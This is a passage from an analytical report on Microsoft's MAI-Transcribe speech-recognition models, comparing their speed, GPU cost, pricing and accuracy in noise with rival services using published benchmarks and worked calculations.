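Scribe v2 has become faster since April, and in December it was well above MAI-Transcribe-1's 69x. Gemini 3.1 Pro is slow partly because of its "High" setting, which presumably makes it reason at length before it answers. On the "Low" setting it runs at 52x but makes more errors.

MAI-Transcribe-1's speed of 69x was high for such an accurate model, but not for transcription models in general. Deepgram's Nova-3, which was already on sale in April, is many times faster, though its English error rate is 5.2%, compared with 3.0% for MAI-Transcribe-1. NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT, a small open model, exceeds 500x. Its decoder can skip several slices of sound at a time, which greatly reduces computation.

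The two Whisper entries use the same published weights, yet one service is more than 80 times as fast as the other. Much of a speed factor therefore depends on the provider's hardware and software and on how many customers share each GPU. Microsoft both built and ran MAI-Transcribe-1, so the 69x figure cannot show how much of the speed came from the model's design.

### Why long recordings gain the most

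A decoder writes one token at a time, and each step has to wait for the one before, so an hour of speech at 150 words a minute takes at least 9,000 steps in sequence. If the software cuts the recording into 30-second chunks, each chunk has only about 75 words, and the decoder can work on many chunks at once. This is faster because a GPU spends much of each step fetching the model's parameters from memory, and it can use the same parameters for eight chunks in little more time than for one.

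Suppose a recording has *n* chunks, the GPU processes *p* of them together, each round takes *t* seconds and the fixed delay is *c*. The total wait is

T = c + ⌈n/p⌉ · t

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of rounds. With a fixed delay of 1 second and 0.4 seconds per round, the results are:

| Recording | Chunks | One chunk at a time | Eight at a time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
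| 30 seconds | 1 | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | none |
| 5 minutes | 10 | 5.0 s | 1.8 s | 2.8 times |
| 1 hour | 120 | 49 s | 7.0 s | 7 times |

The 30-second clip is too short to split, so parallel processing doesn't speed it up, and the fixed delay makes up most of its total time. The hour-long recording gets nearly the full speedup from processing eight chunks at once.

Splitting can also reduce accuracy near the cuts, but software can limit this by cutting at pauses or letting neighbouring chunks overlap. When a service can't handle a full earnings call, Artificial Analysis splits the call into pieces of about nine minutes, or about 30 seconds if necessary, cutting at pauses where it can.

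Microsoft has not disclosed whether its models work this way, but the improvement in MAI-Transcribe-1.5 is consistent with it. Microsoft AI says the new model is up to five times as fast as MAI-Transcribe-1, especially on long recordings, and attributes the gain to better handling of long audio. Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-1.5 (Speech API multipart patterns)*, a notebook of sample code, gives the maximum as 5.7 times. On the Artificial Analysis test, speed rose fourfold, from 69x to 276x. Shorter test recordings could explain the smaller gain.

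### The successors' speeds

An hour of audio took less time with each new version:

| Model | Speed factor at release | Time per hour of audio | Microsoft's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Transcribe-1 (April) | 69x | 52 s | 53 s |
| MAI-Transcribe-1.5 (June) | 276x | 13 s | under 15 s |
| MAI-Transcribe-2 (September) | 411x | 9 s | about 10 s |
| MAI-Transcribe-2.5 (December) | about 420x (inferred) | about 8.5 s | under 6 s |

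The 53 seconds comes from Microsoft AI's June chart description, which gave the first two models the same time. It closely matches the 69x that Artificial Analysis measured for MAI-Transcribe-1, so the description is probably wrong only about version 1.5. Artificial Analysis also measured the 411x for MAI-Transcribe-2, which Build Fast with AI reported in a review of the model.

The figure for MAI-Transcribe-2.5 needs more explanation. Microsoft states in its notes that the comparisons with rivals use Artificial Analysis speed factors, but that its throughput and latency figures are internal measurements. The time of under 6 seconds, a speed factor above 600, appears to be one of the internal figures. The rival comparisons point to a lower speed. Microsoft gives version 2.5 as 7.5 times as fast as Scribe v3, 8.7 times as fast as GPT-Transcribe and 3.7 times as fast as Gemini 3.5 Transcribe,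 according to IT之家. Multiplying by those models' speeds in early December gives

- 7.5 × 57.5 = 431x from Scribe v3
- 8.7 × 48.7 = 424x from GPT-Transcribe
- 3.7 × 111.8 = 414x from Gemini 3.5 Transcribe

The three results are so close that Microsoft very likely used a measurement of about 420x. MAI-Transcribe-2 ran at 350x in the same table, so version 2.5 was about 1.2 times as fast on this test. Microsoft, however, advertises version 2.5 as twice as fast.

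Both can be right, because a customer waits for the upload as well as the transcription. An hour of MP3 audio at 128 kilobits per second is about 58 MB, which takes 4.6 seconds to upload over a 100-megabit connection. If the model then takes 6 seconds, the upload accounts for over 40% of the wait, and a faster model would save little time. Version 1.5 saved about 39 seconds per hour of audio compared with MAI-Transcribe-1, and later versions have saved only a few seconds more.

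By early December, MAI-Transcribe-1.5 had slowed from 276x at release to 79x, so an hour of audio took 45 seconds, nearly as long as with the first model. Microsoft may have moved GPUs to the newer models, which would also explain why MAI-Transcribe-2 slowed much less, from 411x to 350x. A change in the test recordings is a less likely cause, because Scribe v2 became faster over the same period.

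Microsoft's lead over its rivals shrank as well. In September, Microsoft AI cited Artificial Analysis results in which MAI-Transcribe-2 was ten times as fast as GPT-Transcribe, seven times as fast as Scribe v2 and five times as fast as Gemini 3.5 Transcribe. In the December table, those ratios are 7.2, 3.5 and 3.1.

### Live speech

Microsoft recommended MAI-Transcribe-1 for real-time tasks in its launch post but ruled out real-time transcription in the model card, probably because the two documents used "real time" in different senses. The model could transcribe a short recording quickly, which is enough for dictation or a voice agent that waits for the caller to finish a sentence. It could not do streaming transcription, which is what developers usually mean by real-time transcription.

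For live captions, Microsoft AI suggested sending the audio in chunks. If a chunk lasts *C* seconds and the reply takes *R* seconds, its first word appears *C* + *R* seconds after the speaker says it, and its last word after *R* seconds. With five-second chunks and one-second replies, captions run between one and six seconds behind the speaker. Cutting the chunks to two seconds reduces the longest delay to three seconds but raises the number of requests from 720 to 1,800 an hour.

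A high speed factor does little to reduce the delay in live captions. At 69x, transcribing a five-second chunk of audio would take about 0.07 seconds, so nearly all of the delay comes from waiting for the chunk to end and from the fixed overhead of each request. In September, when MAI-Transcribe-2 could transcribe an hour of audio in about ten seconds, Microsoft AI still recommended chunks for live captions.

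In June, Microsoft promised a way to stream audio directly. On October 1, it released MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming, which it announced in *Our first streaming transcription model debuts at no. 1 on Artificial Analysis* (Microsoft AI, 2026). Microsoft AI reports an English error rate of 2.5% and a latency of about 128 milliseconds.

Artificial Analysis introduced its streaming test in June, using the same eight hours of English as its batch test. Its software plays the audio to the service at normal speed, usually in pieces of 20 milliseconds. Streaming services send back partial text, which they may still change, and final text, which they won't. When a separate program detects that the speaker has stopped, the software asks for the final text and times how long it takes to arrive, including network delay. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-WER Streaming, our new benchmark measuring streaming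 Speech to Text models* (2026) gives the results for the leading models in June:

| Model | WER of final text | Delay after speech ends |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming (October) | 2.5% | about 0.13 s |
| Cartesia Ink-2 (June) | 3.59% | 0.21 s |
| Scribe v2 Realtime (June) | 3.64% | 0.14 s |
| Deepgram Flux (June) | 7.36% | 0.02 s |

Microsoft's model made about 30% fewer errors than the most accurate model in June, with a shorter delay. It was also more accurate than MAI-Transcribe-1 was in April (3.0%), even though MAI-Transcribe-1 could use the whole recording. Its 0.13-second delay may not be directly comparable with the others, because Microsoft labels it "model inference", which would normally exclude network time.

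A person talking to a voice agent waits longer than any of these delays. The delays are measured only after the detector has used a short silence to identify the end of speech, and the agent must then generate an answer and speak it. For captions, partial text matters more, since viewers want to see words before the sentence ends.

The streaming model covers the same 60 languages as MAI-Transcribe-2 but lacks its speaker labels, word timestamps and keyword lists. A company that wants live meeting captions and a transcript with speakers' names afterwards would therefore have to run the audio through both models.

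## GPU cost and price

Microsoft has stated its cost claim for MAI-Transcribe-1 both in money and in number of GPUs. Moneypenny announced the model "at approximately 50% lower GPU cost than leading alternatives", and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Bets on Proprietary AI to Reduce Costs* reports that Suleyman told The Verge the models run at roughly half the GPU cost of comparable systems. Suleyman also told VentureBeat that Microsoft needs only half as many GPUs to run the model as its best competitors need for theirs. The two claims are equivalent only if MAI-Transcribe-1 and the competing models run on the same type of GPU, at the same price, and do the same work in the same time.

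### How to calculate GPU cost

A GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour. The GPU cost of transcribing an hour of audio is

C = G · P

where G is the number of GPU-hours the job takes and P is the price of one GPU-hour. A company that owns its GPUs can work out P by spreading the purchase price over their working life and adding electricity and upkeep.

Suppose a rival needs ten GPUs to keep up with 1,000 hours of recordings arriving every hour, and each GPU costs $2 an hour. The prices here are invented:

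| | GPUs | Price per GPU-hour | GPU cost per hour of audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | 10 | $2 | 2 cents |
| Half as many of the same GPU | 5 | $2 | 1 cent |
| Half as many of a faster, dearer GPU | 5 | $4 | 2 cents |
| As many of a cheaper GPU | 10 | $1 | 1 cent |

The number of GPUs or their total cost can halve without the other changing. GPU prices also change for reasons unrelated to any speech model. For example, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has announced price cuts of up to 45% on machines with NVIDIA GPUs. Comparing two identical models, one at the old price and one at the new, could therefore show a saving of up to 45%.

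The cost of transcription depends on the workload as much as on the GPU price. A service needs enough GPUs for its busiest hour, and it still pays for them when they are idle at night. If they're busy half the time, each hour of audio costs twice as much as it would at full load. So a company that tested its own model at full load but took a rival's cost from ordinary daily traffic could also find a 50% saving where none existed.

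### Why speed does not establish cost

Splitting an hour-long file over four GPUs can cut the wait from 60 seconds to 15, but it doesn't change the GPU cost. At $3 per GPU-hour:

- One GPU: 1 × 60/3,600 × $3 = 5 cents
- Four GPUs: 4 × 15/3,600 × $3 = 5 cents

In practice four GPUs would cost slightly more, because splitting and rejoining the file takes some work. The cheapest arrangement can also be the slowest. If one GPU transcribes eight such files at once in 120 seconds, each file uses 15 seconds of GPU time and costs 1.25 cents.

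Microsoft reported that MAI-Transcribe-1 was 2.5 times as fast as Azure Fast, but its GPU cost could still be lower, equal or higher. The baselines also differ, since Microsoft compared speed with Azure Fast, its own service, and cost with "leading alternatives".

### The evidence for the 50% figure

Moneypenny wrote that MAI-Transcribe-1 had "nearly half the GPU cost" when benchmarked against leading transcription models, but Microsoft published no measurement to support the figure. The footnote to the claim contains only the FLEURS accuracy rankings. It doesn't specify the models in the cost comparison, the type of GPU, the recordings or the number of files processed together.

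In the other launch documents, Suleyman called the model "incredibly efficient" without giving a GPU cost, and the Microsoft AI model card lists only the price. Microsoft repeats the claim on its Azure AI labs page and adds that the saving did not come from sacrificing language coverage, but it reports no test there either.

Three weeks after the launch, a Microsoft employee used a different comparison, listing "lower GPU cost compared to prior Azure speech offerings" among the model's highlights without giving a percentage (kumar_rahul, 2026, *Microsoft's New In‑House AI Models (MAI‑Transcribe, MAI‑Voice, MAI‑Image)*). Both statements may be true, but neither supports the other, because a model could be much cheaper to run than an old Azure recogniser and no cheaper than a competitor's.

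Microsoft could certainly measure the earlier Azure services, because it runs them. It could measure only some of its competitors' models directly. What follows is inference from who runs each model, since Microsoft has not described its method:

- **Whisper-large-v3.** Microsoft could download the weights and run them on the same GPUs as its own model. The same goes for the open models from Cohere and Mistral that The Decoder mentioned at the launch.
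- **OpenAI's GPT-Transcribe.** Microsoft probably could measure this too. It has licence rights to everything OpenAI builds through 2032, according to VentureBeat, and its October price list, Microsoft's *Unified Speech Services för tal-till-text, text-till-tal och talöversättning*, includes several OpenAI models that it serves through Azure.
- **Scribe v2 and Gemini.** Microsoft probably could not. An outside customer sees the price and the waiting time, but not how many processors did the work. Google also runs its Gemini models largely on its own TPU chips, so they may not have a GPU cost at all.

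The most likely baselines are therefore Whisper, another OpenAI model, or both. Whisper-large-v3 dates from 2023, and OpenAI later released a much cheaper version, so halving the original's cost would have been ordinary by 2026. It would have been remarkable to halve the cost of Scribe v2, which was more accurate in English, but Microsoft probably couldn't tell whether it had.

### What makes this type of model cheaper to run

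A smaller model needs less arithmetic for each slice of audio and each token of text. Shrinking the decoder saves the most time, because fetching its parameters from memory for every token often takes longer than the arithmetic.

Take an invented decoder with 1 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits (two bytes). That makes 2 GB to fetch per step. A GPU that reads 2,000 GB a second needs one thousandth of a second for this, so the 9,000 or so tokens in an hour of speech take 9 seconds. There are three ways to reduce that:

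| Change | Data fetched per step | GPU time per hour of audio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 GB | 9 s |
| Lower numerical precision: 8 bits per parameter | 1 GB | 4.5 s |
| Shorter decoder: a quarter of the layers | 0.5 GB | 2.3 s |
| Batching: eight recordings together | 2 GB, shared by eight | 1.1 s |
| All three | 0.25 GB, shared by eight | 0.14 s |

Real savings are smaller because this leaves out the encoder and the arithmetic. Each method also has a drawback. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits can introduce errors. Batching makes some customers wait for others. A decoder with fewer layers may model language less well, although the loss can be slight. OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3-turbo has 4 decoder layers instead of 32, which roughly halves the model's total size. In the late-November table by Artificial Analysis, the turbo model had an English error rate of 4.6% on one hosting service, while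 the full model had 4.1% and 4.5% on two others.

NVIDIA's Parakeet has only 0.6 billion parameters, and HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Cost-effective multilingual audio transcription at scale with Parakeet-TDT and AWS Batch* puts its computing cost at fractions of a cent per hour of audio. According to NVIDIA's *How do I set up a speech transcription pipeline* (2026), Parakeet can transcribe 3,386 hours of audio per hour on one A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about 0.06 cents per hour of audio.

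A set-up on Amazon's cloud with a smaller GPU was slower but still very cheap. AWS News Feed's *Cost-effective multilingual audio transcription at scale with Parakeet-TDT and AWS Batch* (2026) reports a processing time of 0.24 seconds per minute of audio, or 14.4 seconds per hour. It lists the cost as $0.00011 per hour of audio, but the figure is more likely per minute, or 0.66 cents per hour, because the listed cost would require a machine that rents for less than 3 cents an hour. Parakeet covers 25 European languages, so it could not replace MAI-Transcribe-1 for Arabic or Japanese.

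Better software can also cut the cost of running the same model. AWS describes a Whisper system on Inferentia2, an Amazon chip used in place of a GPU. Engineers loaded the model in advance and changed how the software padded the audio, which cut the processing time for an hour-long file from 20 minutes to 10. They also ran two jobs on each chip instead of one. If these savings are separate, together they cut the chip time for an hour of audio from 20 minutes to 5.

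Suleyman attributed the efficiency gains to the architecture and the data. The architecture could include a smaller network or a shorter decoder. Better training data doesn't make a given network faster, but it can let a smaller network reach the same accuracy. His explanation is plausible, but batching and similar software changes can also more than double efficiency. If Microsoft compared a carefully tuned service with a plain installation of Whisper, much of the 50% could have come from the tuning.

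### The launch price

Microsoft charged $0.36 per hour of audio for MAI-Transcribe-1. This equals $6.00 per 1,000 minutes, a unit often used in price tables.

Few reliable list prices for its competitors survive from April itself. Wring (2026), a guide dated March 15, put Amazon Transcribe at $1.44 per hour, though it may already have been out of date. For most of the others, the late-November table by Artificial Analysis is the best guide, with the risk that some prices had changed since April. Scribe v2's price at least seems stable, since eWeek's *Microsoft Takes on OpenAI and Google With 10-Cent AI Transcription* also gave about $0.22 per hour after MAI-Transcribe-2 came out in September. The error rates below are for English, and only the first row dates from April:

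| | Price per hour | Price per 1,000 minutes | AA-WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Transcribe-1 | $0.36 | $6.00 | 3.0% |
| Scribe v2 | $0.22 | $3.67 | 2.2% |
| Voxtral Small | $0.24 | $4.00 | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | $0.36 | $6.00 | 4.0% |
| Whisper-large-v3 on fal.ai | $0.07 | $1.15 | 4.1% |
| Amazon Transcribe | $0.36 | $6.00 | 4.1% |
| Google Chirp 3 | $0.96 | $16.00 | 4.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.07 | $1.10 | 3.4% |
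| Gemini 3 Flash (High) | $0.25 | $4.17 | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (High) | $1.09 | $18.15 | 2.8% |

If ElevenLabs and Mistral charged the same prices in April, Scribe v2 and Voxtral Small were both cheaper than MAI-Transcribe-1 and at least as accurate in English. However, Suleyman claimed the best price-performance only among large cloud providers, and neither company is one.

### Testing the claim against Amazon and Google

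The comparison with Amazon supports the claim. If the Amazon price given by Wring was current, Microsoft charged a quarter as much. By August, AWS's *Amazon Transcribe Pricing* listed batch transcription at $0.006 per minute, the same as Microsoft's price, but Amazon's recogniser made over a third more errors in English than Microsoft's.

Amazon's price included speaker labels and custom vocabularies, which MAI-Transcribe-1 lacked, so a call centre that needed them might still have preferred Amazon. But Amazon bills for at least 15 seconds per request, which triples the effective price of a five-second voice command to $1.08 per hour, whereas Microsoft bills by the second.

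Google is harder to beat because it sells transcription in several ways. Google Cloud's *Speech-to-Text pricing*, as of August, starts at $0.016 per minute, nearly three times Microsoft's price, and falls with volume to $0.004 for minutes beyond 2 million a month. The first 2 million minutes cost $21,000, so for a customer with *x* million minutes a month the bills are equal when

21,000 + 4,000(x − 2) = 6,000x

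which gives *x* = 6.5. Above 6.5 million minutes, or about 108,000 hours, Google's standard service was cheaper than Microsoft's list price. Google also offered "dynamic batch" at $0.003 per minute, half of Microsoft's price, for customers who could wait. When Google Cloud introduced this option, it described the wait as up to 24 hours and the discount as 75%. Even at that smaller discount, the price would have been a third below Microsoft's.

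Google's general-purpose Gemini models are the strongest counterexample. Gemini 3 Flash on its "High" setting had about the same English error rate as MAI-Transcribe-1 and cost 30% less, if the November price applied in April. It was much slower, at about 20x against 69x. The result therefore depends on whether "performance" includes speed, and Microsoft did not define the term.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, probably the Google model in Microsoft's FLEURS comparison, cost less than a fifth as much as MAI-Transcribe-1, but its error rate was 0.4 percentage points higher. In 1,000 minutes of speech at 150 words a minute, that comes to 600 more errors. MAI-Transcribe-1 cost $4.90 more for the same audio, or about 0.8 cents per error avoided. That is good value for a company that pays people to correct its transcripts, but probably poor value for one that only wants to search an archive by keyword.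 The calculation is rough because the two error rates come from slightly different versions of the scoring rules.

In the VentureBeat interview, Suleyman went further and called Microsoft's new models the cheapest of any hyperscaler (the largest cloud companies), naming Amazon and Google. The prices of Flash-Lite and dynamic batch make that very doubtful for transcription. CostBench's *Microsoft Speech Services Pricing 2026* also lists Azure's older batch service at $0.18 per hour, half the price of the new model.

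### From $0.36 to $0.10

MAI-Transcribe-1.5 kept the $0.36 price in June. In September, Microsoft cut it by 72% for the next model:

| Model | Price per hour | Price per 1,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Transcribe-1 (April) | $0.36 | $6.00 |
| MAI-Transcribe-1.5 (June) | $0.36 | $6.00 |
| MAI-Transcribe-2 (September) | $0.10 | $1.67 |
| MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming (October) | $0.54 | $9.00 |
| MAI-Transcribe-2.5 (December) | $0.10 | $1.67 |

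Microsoft AI credited the lower price to MAI-Transcribe-2's speed and throughput, but also called it a limited-time offer until the end of the year. Microsoft's October price list gives the same end date, December 31, 2026. On December 3, Microsoft announced MAI-Transcribe-2.5 at $0.10 without mentioning an end date. Customers can't yet be sure what either model will cost in 2027.

At $0.10, Microsoft had a much stronger case for the best price-performance of any large cloud provider. In late November, MAI-Transcribe-2 had an English error rate of 2.0%, compared with 2.6% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, which cost three times as much, and 4.1% for Amazon Transcribe. But more than a dozen services in the same Artificial Analysis table cost less, including Flash-Lite and several versions of Whisper, so Microsoft AI was wrong to describe MAI-Transcribe-2 as the cheapest speech recognition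 model in the world. One of the cheaper services, from China Telecom, had the same 2.0% error rate at $1.51 per 1,000 minutes, though it was about 20 times slower.

The low price applies only to complete recordings; the streaming version costs more than five times as much. According to Artificial Analysis, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 priced at $9 per 1,000 minutes, above rivals* (2026), the streaming price is level with that of Google's live service and above the $6.50 that ElevenLabs and Deepgram charge. Live speech probably costs more to process because the provider has to keep capacity ready while each person talks and can't hold audio back to fill a batch.

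### Why the price does not reveal the cost

A price reflects the cost of GPUs, idle capacity, networks, staff and model development, plus the seller's profit or minus its loss. Companies also set prices by what customers will pay. Snowflake sold one transcription function at $0.47, $0.70 or $0.94 per hour, depending on the customer's subscription. In June it moved everyone to about $0.35, according to its *Planned price reduction for Cortex AI_TRANSCRIBE* (2026). The more expensive subscriptions include other benefits, but the GPUs probably don't cost twice as much for one customer as for another.

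Prices for the same open model also vary widely. In late November, Whisper-large-v3 cost $1.15 per 1,000 minutes on fal.ai and $4.23 on Replicate. Together AI charged $1.50 for Parakeet. Machine time on the Amazon set-up cost about $0.11 for the same amount of audio, if that figure was per minute.

In August, Microsoft's *Enterprise-grade voice intelligence you can trust at global scale* listed MAI-Transcribe under "LLM Speech", which had the same price and billing code as Azure Fast. Customers therefore seem to have paid the same for MAI-Transcribe as for the older service. If kumar_rahul was right that MAI-Transcribe used less GPU time, Microsoft kept the saving, although Microsoft AI said at launch that it was "passing efficiency gains directly to customers".

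The saving would have helped Microsoft either way, because it was putting the model into Teams and Copilot, where it pays for the GPUs itself. Customers had less to gain. If a rival's GPU cost were 4 cents per hour of audio and Microsoft's were 2 cents, passing on the whole difference would only have lowered the price from $0.36 to $0.34.

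## Performance on noisy audio

In its launch post, Microsoft AI claimed that MAI-Transcribe-1 reliably handles background noise, low-quality recordings and overlapping speech. FLEURS can't settle this, because it consists of single people reading aloud. The post offers three sample recordings with the model's transcripts instead:

- **Café:** a customer asks to move a 10 p.m. flight to some time before 6 p.m.
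- **Office:** Spanish speakers get ready for a meeting, switch to English when someone else arrives, then say welcome in Spanish.
- **Concert:** someone wants help making a software agent that buys tickets the second they go on sale.

The transcripts are fluent and well punctuated, and the office transcript keeps each language as spoken. Its one apparent error is in a question about whether "my transcribe one" is switched on, which is presumably a phonetic misspelling of MAI-Transcribe-1. The office transcript also reads as if one person were talking, because the model had no diarization.

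A demonstration can show that a model transcribed a particular recording well, but not how often it would do so with others, especially when the seller chooses the recording. Even if Microsoft had picked these three recordings at random, three successes would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. Microsoft AI didn't say how loud the noise was or give an error rate at any noise level.

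### How noise causes errors

Noise adds energy to the spectrogram and hides the speech wherever it is louder. Quiet consonants such as "f" and "th" disappear first, while the much louder vowels often remain. When the encoder's output contains less information about the words, the decoder depends more on the text it has already produced. It may then skip to the next recognisable sound and leave out the hidden word, or produce a fluent phrase that nobody said.

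*The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026) gives an example that combines both. In audio with short bursts of noise between stretches of speech, a speaker says there are "a lot of things about birds that still look like a dinosaur", and the recogniser writes "other things about her that look like a". The two substitutions and four deletions in the 15-word sentence give a word error rate of 40%, which doesn't reflect the change of subject from birds to a woman.

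Invented text can be much longer than the speech it replaces. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a clip that stops after "so Putin took the". One model added 16 invented words to finish the sentence, an error rate of 400%. This clip was cut short rather than noisy, but in both cases the decoder produces words without enough sound to base them on. Cutting live audio into chunks for captions, as Microsoft AI recommended, risks creating such clips.

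### Overlapping speech

When two people talk at once, each voice masks the other, as noise would. A recogniser can leave out background sounds such as clattering cups, but a meeting transcript should usually include both voices. The model therefore has to separate two similar sounds and order the words from both speakers.

When speakers overlap, there is often no single correct order for their words. Suppose one person says "can we move it" while another says "not this week", and the reference puts the first speaker first. A model that writes "can we not this week move it" gets every word right but has a WER of 4/7, or 57%. The transcript is also hard to follow without speaker labels, so MAI-Transcribe-1's lack of diarization made overlapping speech harder to present even when the model recognised every word.

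Concatenated minimum-permutation word error rate (cpWER) avoids the ordering problem. It joins all the words the system assigned to each speaker, compares them with what each real speaker said, and uses the pairing of speakers that gives the fewest errors. A correct word assigned to the wrong speaker still counts as an error.

Overlap is common enough to matter. Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026), in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, used recordings of office meetings in which people talk over each other for about 30% of the speech. On 20 of the meetings, they compared three ways for their own system to deal with it:

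| Treatment of overlapping speech | cpWER |
|---|---|
| Separate the voices, then transcribe each one | 34.4% |
| Transcribe the mixed sound for each speaker | 42.5% |
| Leave it out | 55.4% |

### How researchers test recognisers in noise

The usual measure of noise is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the power of the speech with the power of the noise in decibels (dB):

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(speech power / noise power)

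At 20 dB the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, at 10 dB 10 times, and at 0 dB the two are equal.

One way to test a recogniser is to add noise to an existing recording. If x is the recording and n is the noise, the tester computes

y = x + α · n

and picks α to give the ratio they want. For noise as powerful as the speech, an SNR of 10 dB requires α = √(1/10), or about 0.32. This method gives the tester control. The words, the speaker and the reference transcript stay the same, so any extra errors come from the noise, and repeating the test at 20, 10 and 0 dB shows where a model starts to fail. Microsoft AI could have published a curve of this kind for MAI-Transcribe-1.

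Vispute and colleagues added noise to their office meeting recordings at an average signal-to-noise ratio of 10.1 dB, ranging from 3.3 to 17.5 dB. Steady ambient sound made up 70% of the noise energy, muffled background talk 15%, and short sounds such as keyboards and doors 15%. The original recordings already had some room noise, which the formula counts as part of the signal, so the true ratios were somewhat lower.

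Speech recorded in a quiet room with noise added later is less realistic because people raise their voices and speak differently in loud places. Recordings from noisy places capture this, along with echoes, distance from the microphone and noise that changes from moment to moment. But they have no quiet version for comparison, so if a model does badly on a street interview, the cause could be the traffic, the accent or the casual speech. The people who write the reference transcripts may also mishear.

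A third method, used for the VOiCES collection, falls between the two. Researchers played audiobook sentences through a loudspeaker in a room and recorded them with a distant microphone, with and without background sound. The echoes and the mixing of speech with background sound are real, and the clean originals are available, but the readers weren't speaking over noise.

### Results for current systems

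*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on background noise. Researchers at Hume AI, a voice AI company, tested 40 recognisers (41 elsewhere in the paper) on English clips from online videos. At least three people checked each transcript. The speaker talks over noise such as traffic or a crowd in 315 clips, and over music in 145.

| | Noise | Music |
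|---|---|---|
| Ten best systems | 12.5–19.5% | 2.6–4.0% |
| Median of all systems | 20.5% | 4.8% |

Even the leading systems made an error in every five to eight words when there was noise. Ayllon and colleagues say error rates were higher with noise than with music because crowd noise contains speech, which is hard to separate from the main speaker, while music is easier to filter out. But the noise and music clips contain different speech, so part of the gap may come from how people talk in each kind of video. The noise clips total only about 27 minutes, or some 4,000 words, so an error rate of 12.5% has a margin of error of at least one percentage point, which is still far too small to explain the gap.

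The test included two Microsoft systems, Azure Speech from October 2025 and the general-purpose model Phi-4-multimodal, but no MAI model, so it is unknown where MAI-Transcribe-1 would have ranked. Scribe v2, which beat MAI-Transcribe-1 in English on AA-WER, had the lowest error rate with music, at 2.6%.

#### Meetings

Vispute and colleagues tested seven speech recognisers, none of them MAI models, on 129 office meetings, the same meetings with added noise, and two dinner parties from the CHiME-6 collection, recorded in homes with distant microphones.

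| WER | Office meetings | With added noise | Dinner parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe v2 | 30.4% | 35.8% | 35.0% |
| Nova-3 (Deepgram) | 31.7% | 50.3% | 82.6% |
| Universal-3 Pro (AssemblyAI) | 31.9% | 39.7% | 39.9% |
| Parakeet TDT | 32.7% | 42.3% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 33.1% | 43.4% | 52.3% |
| Whisper-large-v2 | 37.2% | 45.9% | 82.9% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 39.3% | 47.0% | 53.1% |

The error rates of Scribe v2 and Nova-3 were 1.3 points apart on the original office meetings, 14.5 points apart with added noise, and 47.6 points apart at the dinner parties. A buyer who compared them only on the original office recordings would have missed the larger gaps. Error rates were high even without added noise because the microphone was some distance from the speakers and people talked over each other. Some of the errors are only differences in word order. The comparison is also slightly uneven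 because some services were labelling speakers while they transcribed.

#### Dictation

Systems with similar error rates on easy speech can also differ widely on harder speech. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) tested 11 live transcription systems, none of them from Microsoft. Zoom's Scribe and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had nearly the same error rate on English dictation in a quiet room, but on whispered dictation, Zoom's was four times as high.

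One person did all the dictation and whispered only 16 messages, so Mansoor and colleagues repeated the comparison on EARS, a collection in which 107 people read the same passage normally and in a whisper. They also tested the systems on 100 sentences from VOiCES.

| WER | Zoom Scribe | GPT-Live-Transcribe |
|---|---|---|
| Dictation, quiet room | 7.4% | 7.3% |
| Dictation, whispered | 34.7% | 8.8% |
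| EARS, normal voice | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| EARS, whispered | 25.0% | 2.1% |
| VOiCES, clean original | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| VOiCES, distant microphone | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| VOiCES, distant microphone and television | 10.3% | 29.0% |
| VOiCES, distant microphone and several people talking | 38.7% | 85.1% |

Zoom's system was far worse with whispers but far better with background talk, with the lowest error rate of all the systems when the television was on and when several people were talking. Calling a system "robust" therefore means little without a description of the conditions, and Microsoft AI's launch claim combines three different ones.

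Most errors in the hardest conditions were missing words. Zoom's system left out 28% of the words in the whispered dictation, and GPT-Live-Transcribe left out 78% when several people were talking in the background. Invented or extra words never exceeded 7.3% with background talk, so no system was transcribing much of what the other voices said. Gemini 3.5 Transcribe returned nothing within 30 seconds for 67 of the 100 clips with background talk, and Mansoor and colleagues counted these as empty transcripts. Its error rate on the other 33 was 40.3%.

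A transcription service can lose words before the audio reaches its recognition model. Many services first run a voice activity detector, a small program that estimates which parts of the audio contain speech. When Mansoor and colleagues used one to remove apparent silence before running Whisper, the error rate on whispered dictation rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. Customers who sent noisy audio to MAI-Transcribe-1 were likewise testing Microsoft's whole service, including any such filter.

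### Microsoft's evidence for later versions

Microsoft AI repeated the noise claim for versions 1.5 and 2. Its model card for version 1.5 cites the model's lower AA-WER as evidence. But that index doesn't separate noisy recordings from quiet ones, and the noisy AgentTalk recordings account for only about 15% of the score. The error rate on those recordings would have to have fallen by about 4 points to explain the whole 0.6-point improvement over MAI-Transcribe-1. That is possible, but better recognition of account numbers or company names could also have lowered the score, and the revised scoring rules may explain part of the improvement.

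#### WildASR

The evidence for MAI-Transcribe-2.5 is better. Microsoft reported in December that the model had the lowest error rate of any it tested on WildASR, the benchmark that Tay and colleagues introduced. WildASR tests one difficulty at a time in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The difficulties fall into three groups:

- **Recording conditions:** echo, a distant microphone, telephone compression, clipping (distortion from a signal too loud for the equipment) and gaps filled with noise.
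- **Speakers:** children, older adults and people with accents, in English and Chinese only.
- **Content:** very short utterances, sentences that break off, and switches between languages.

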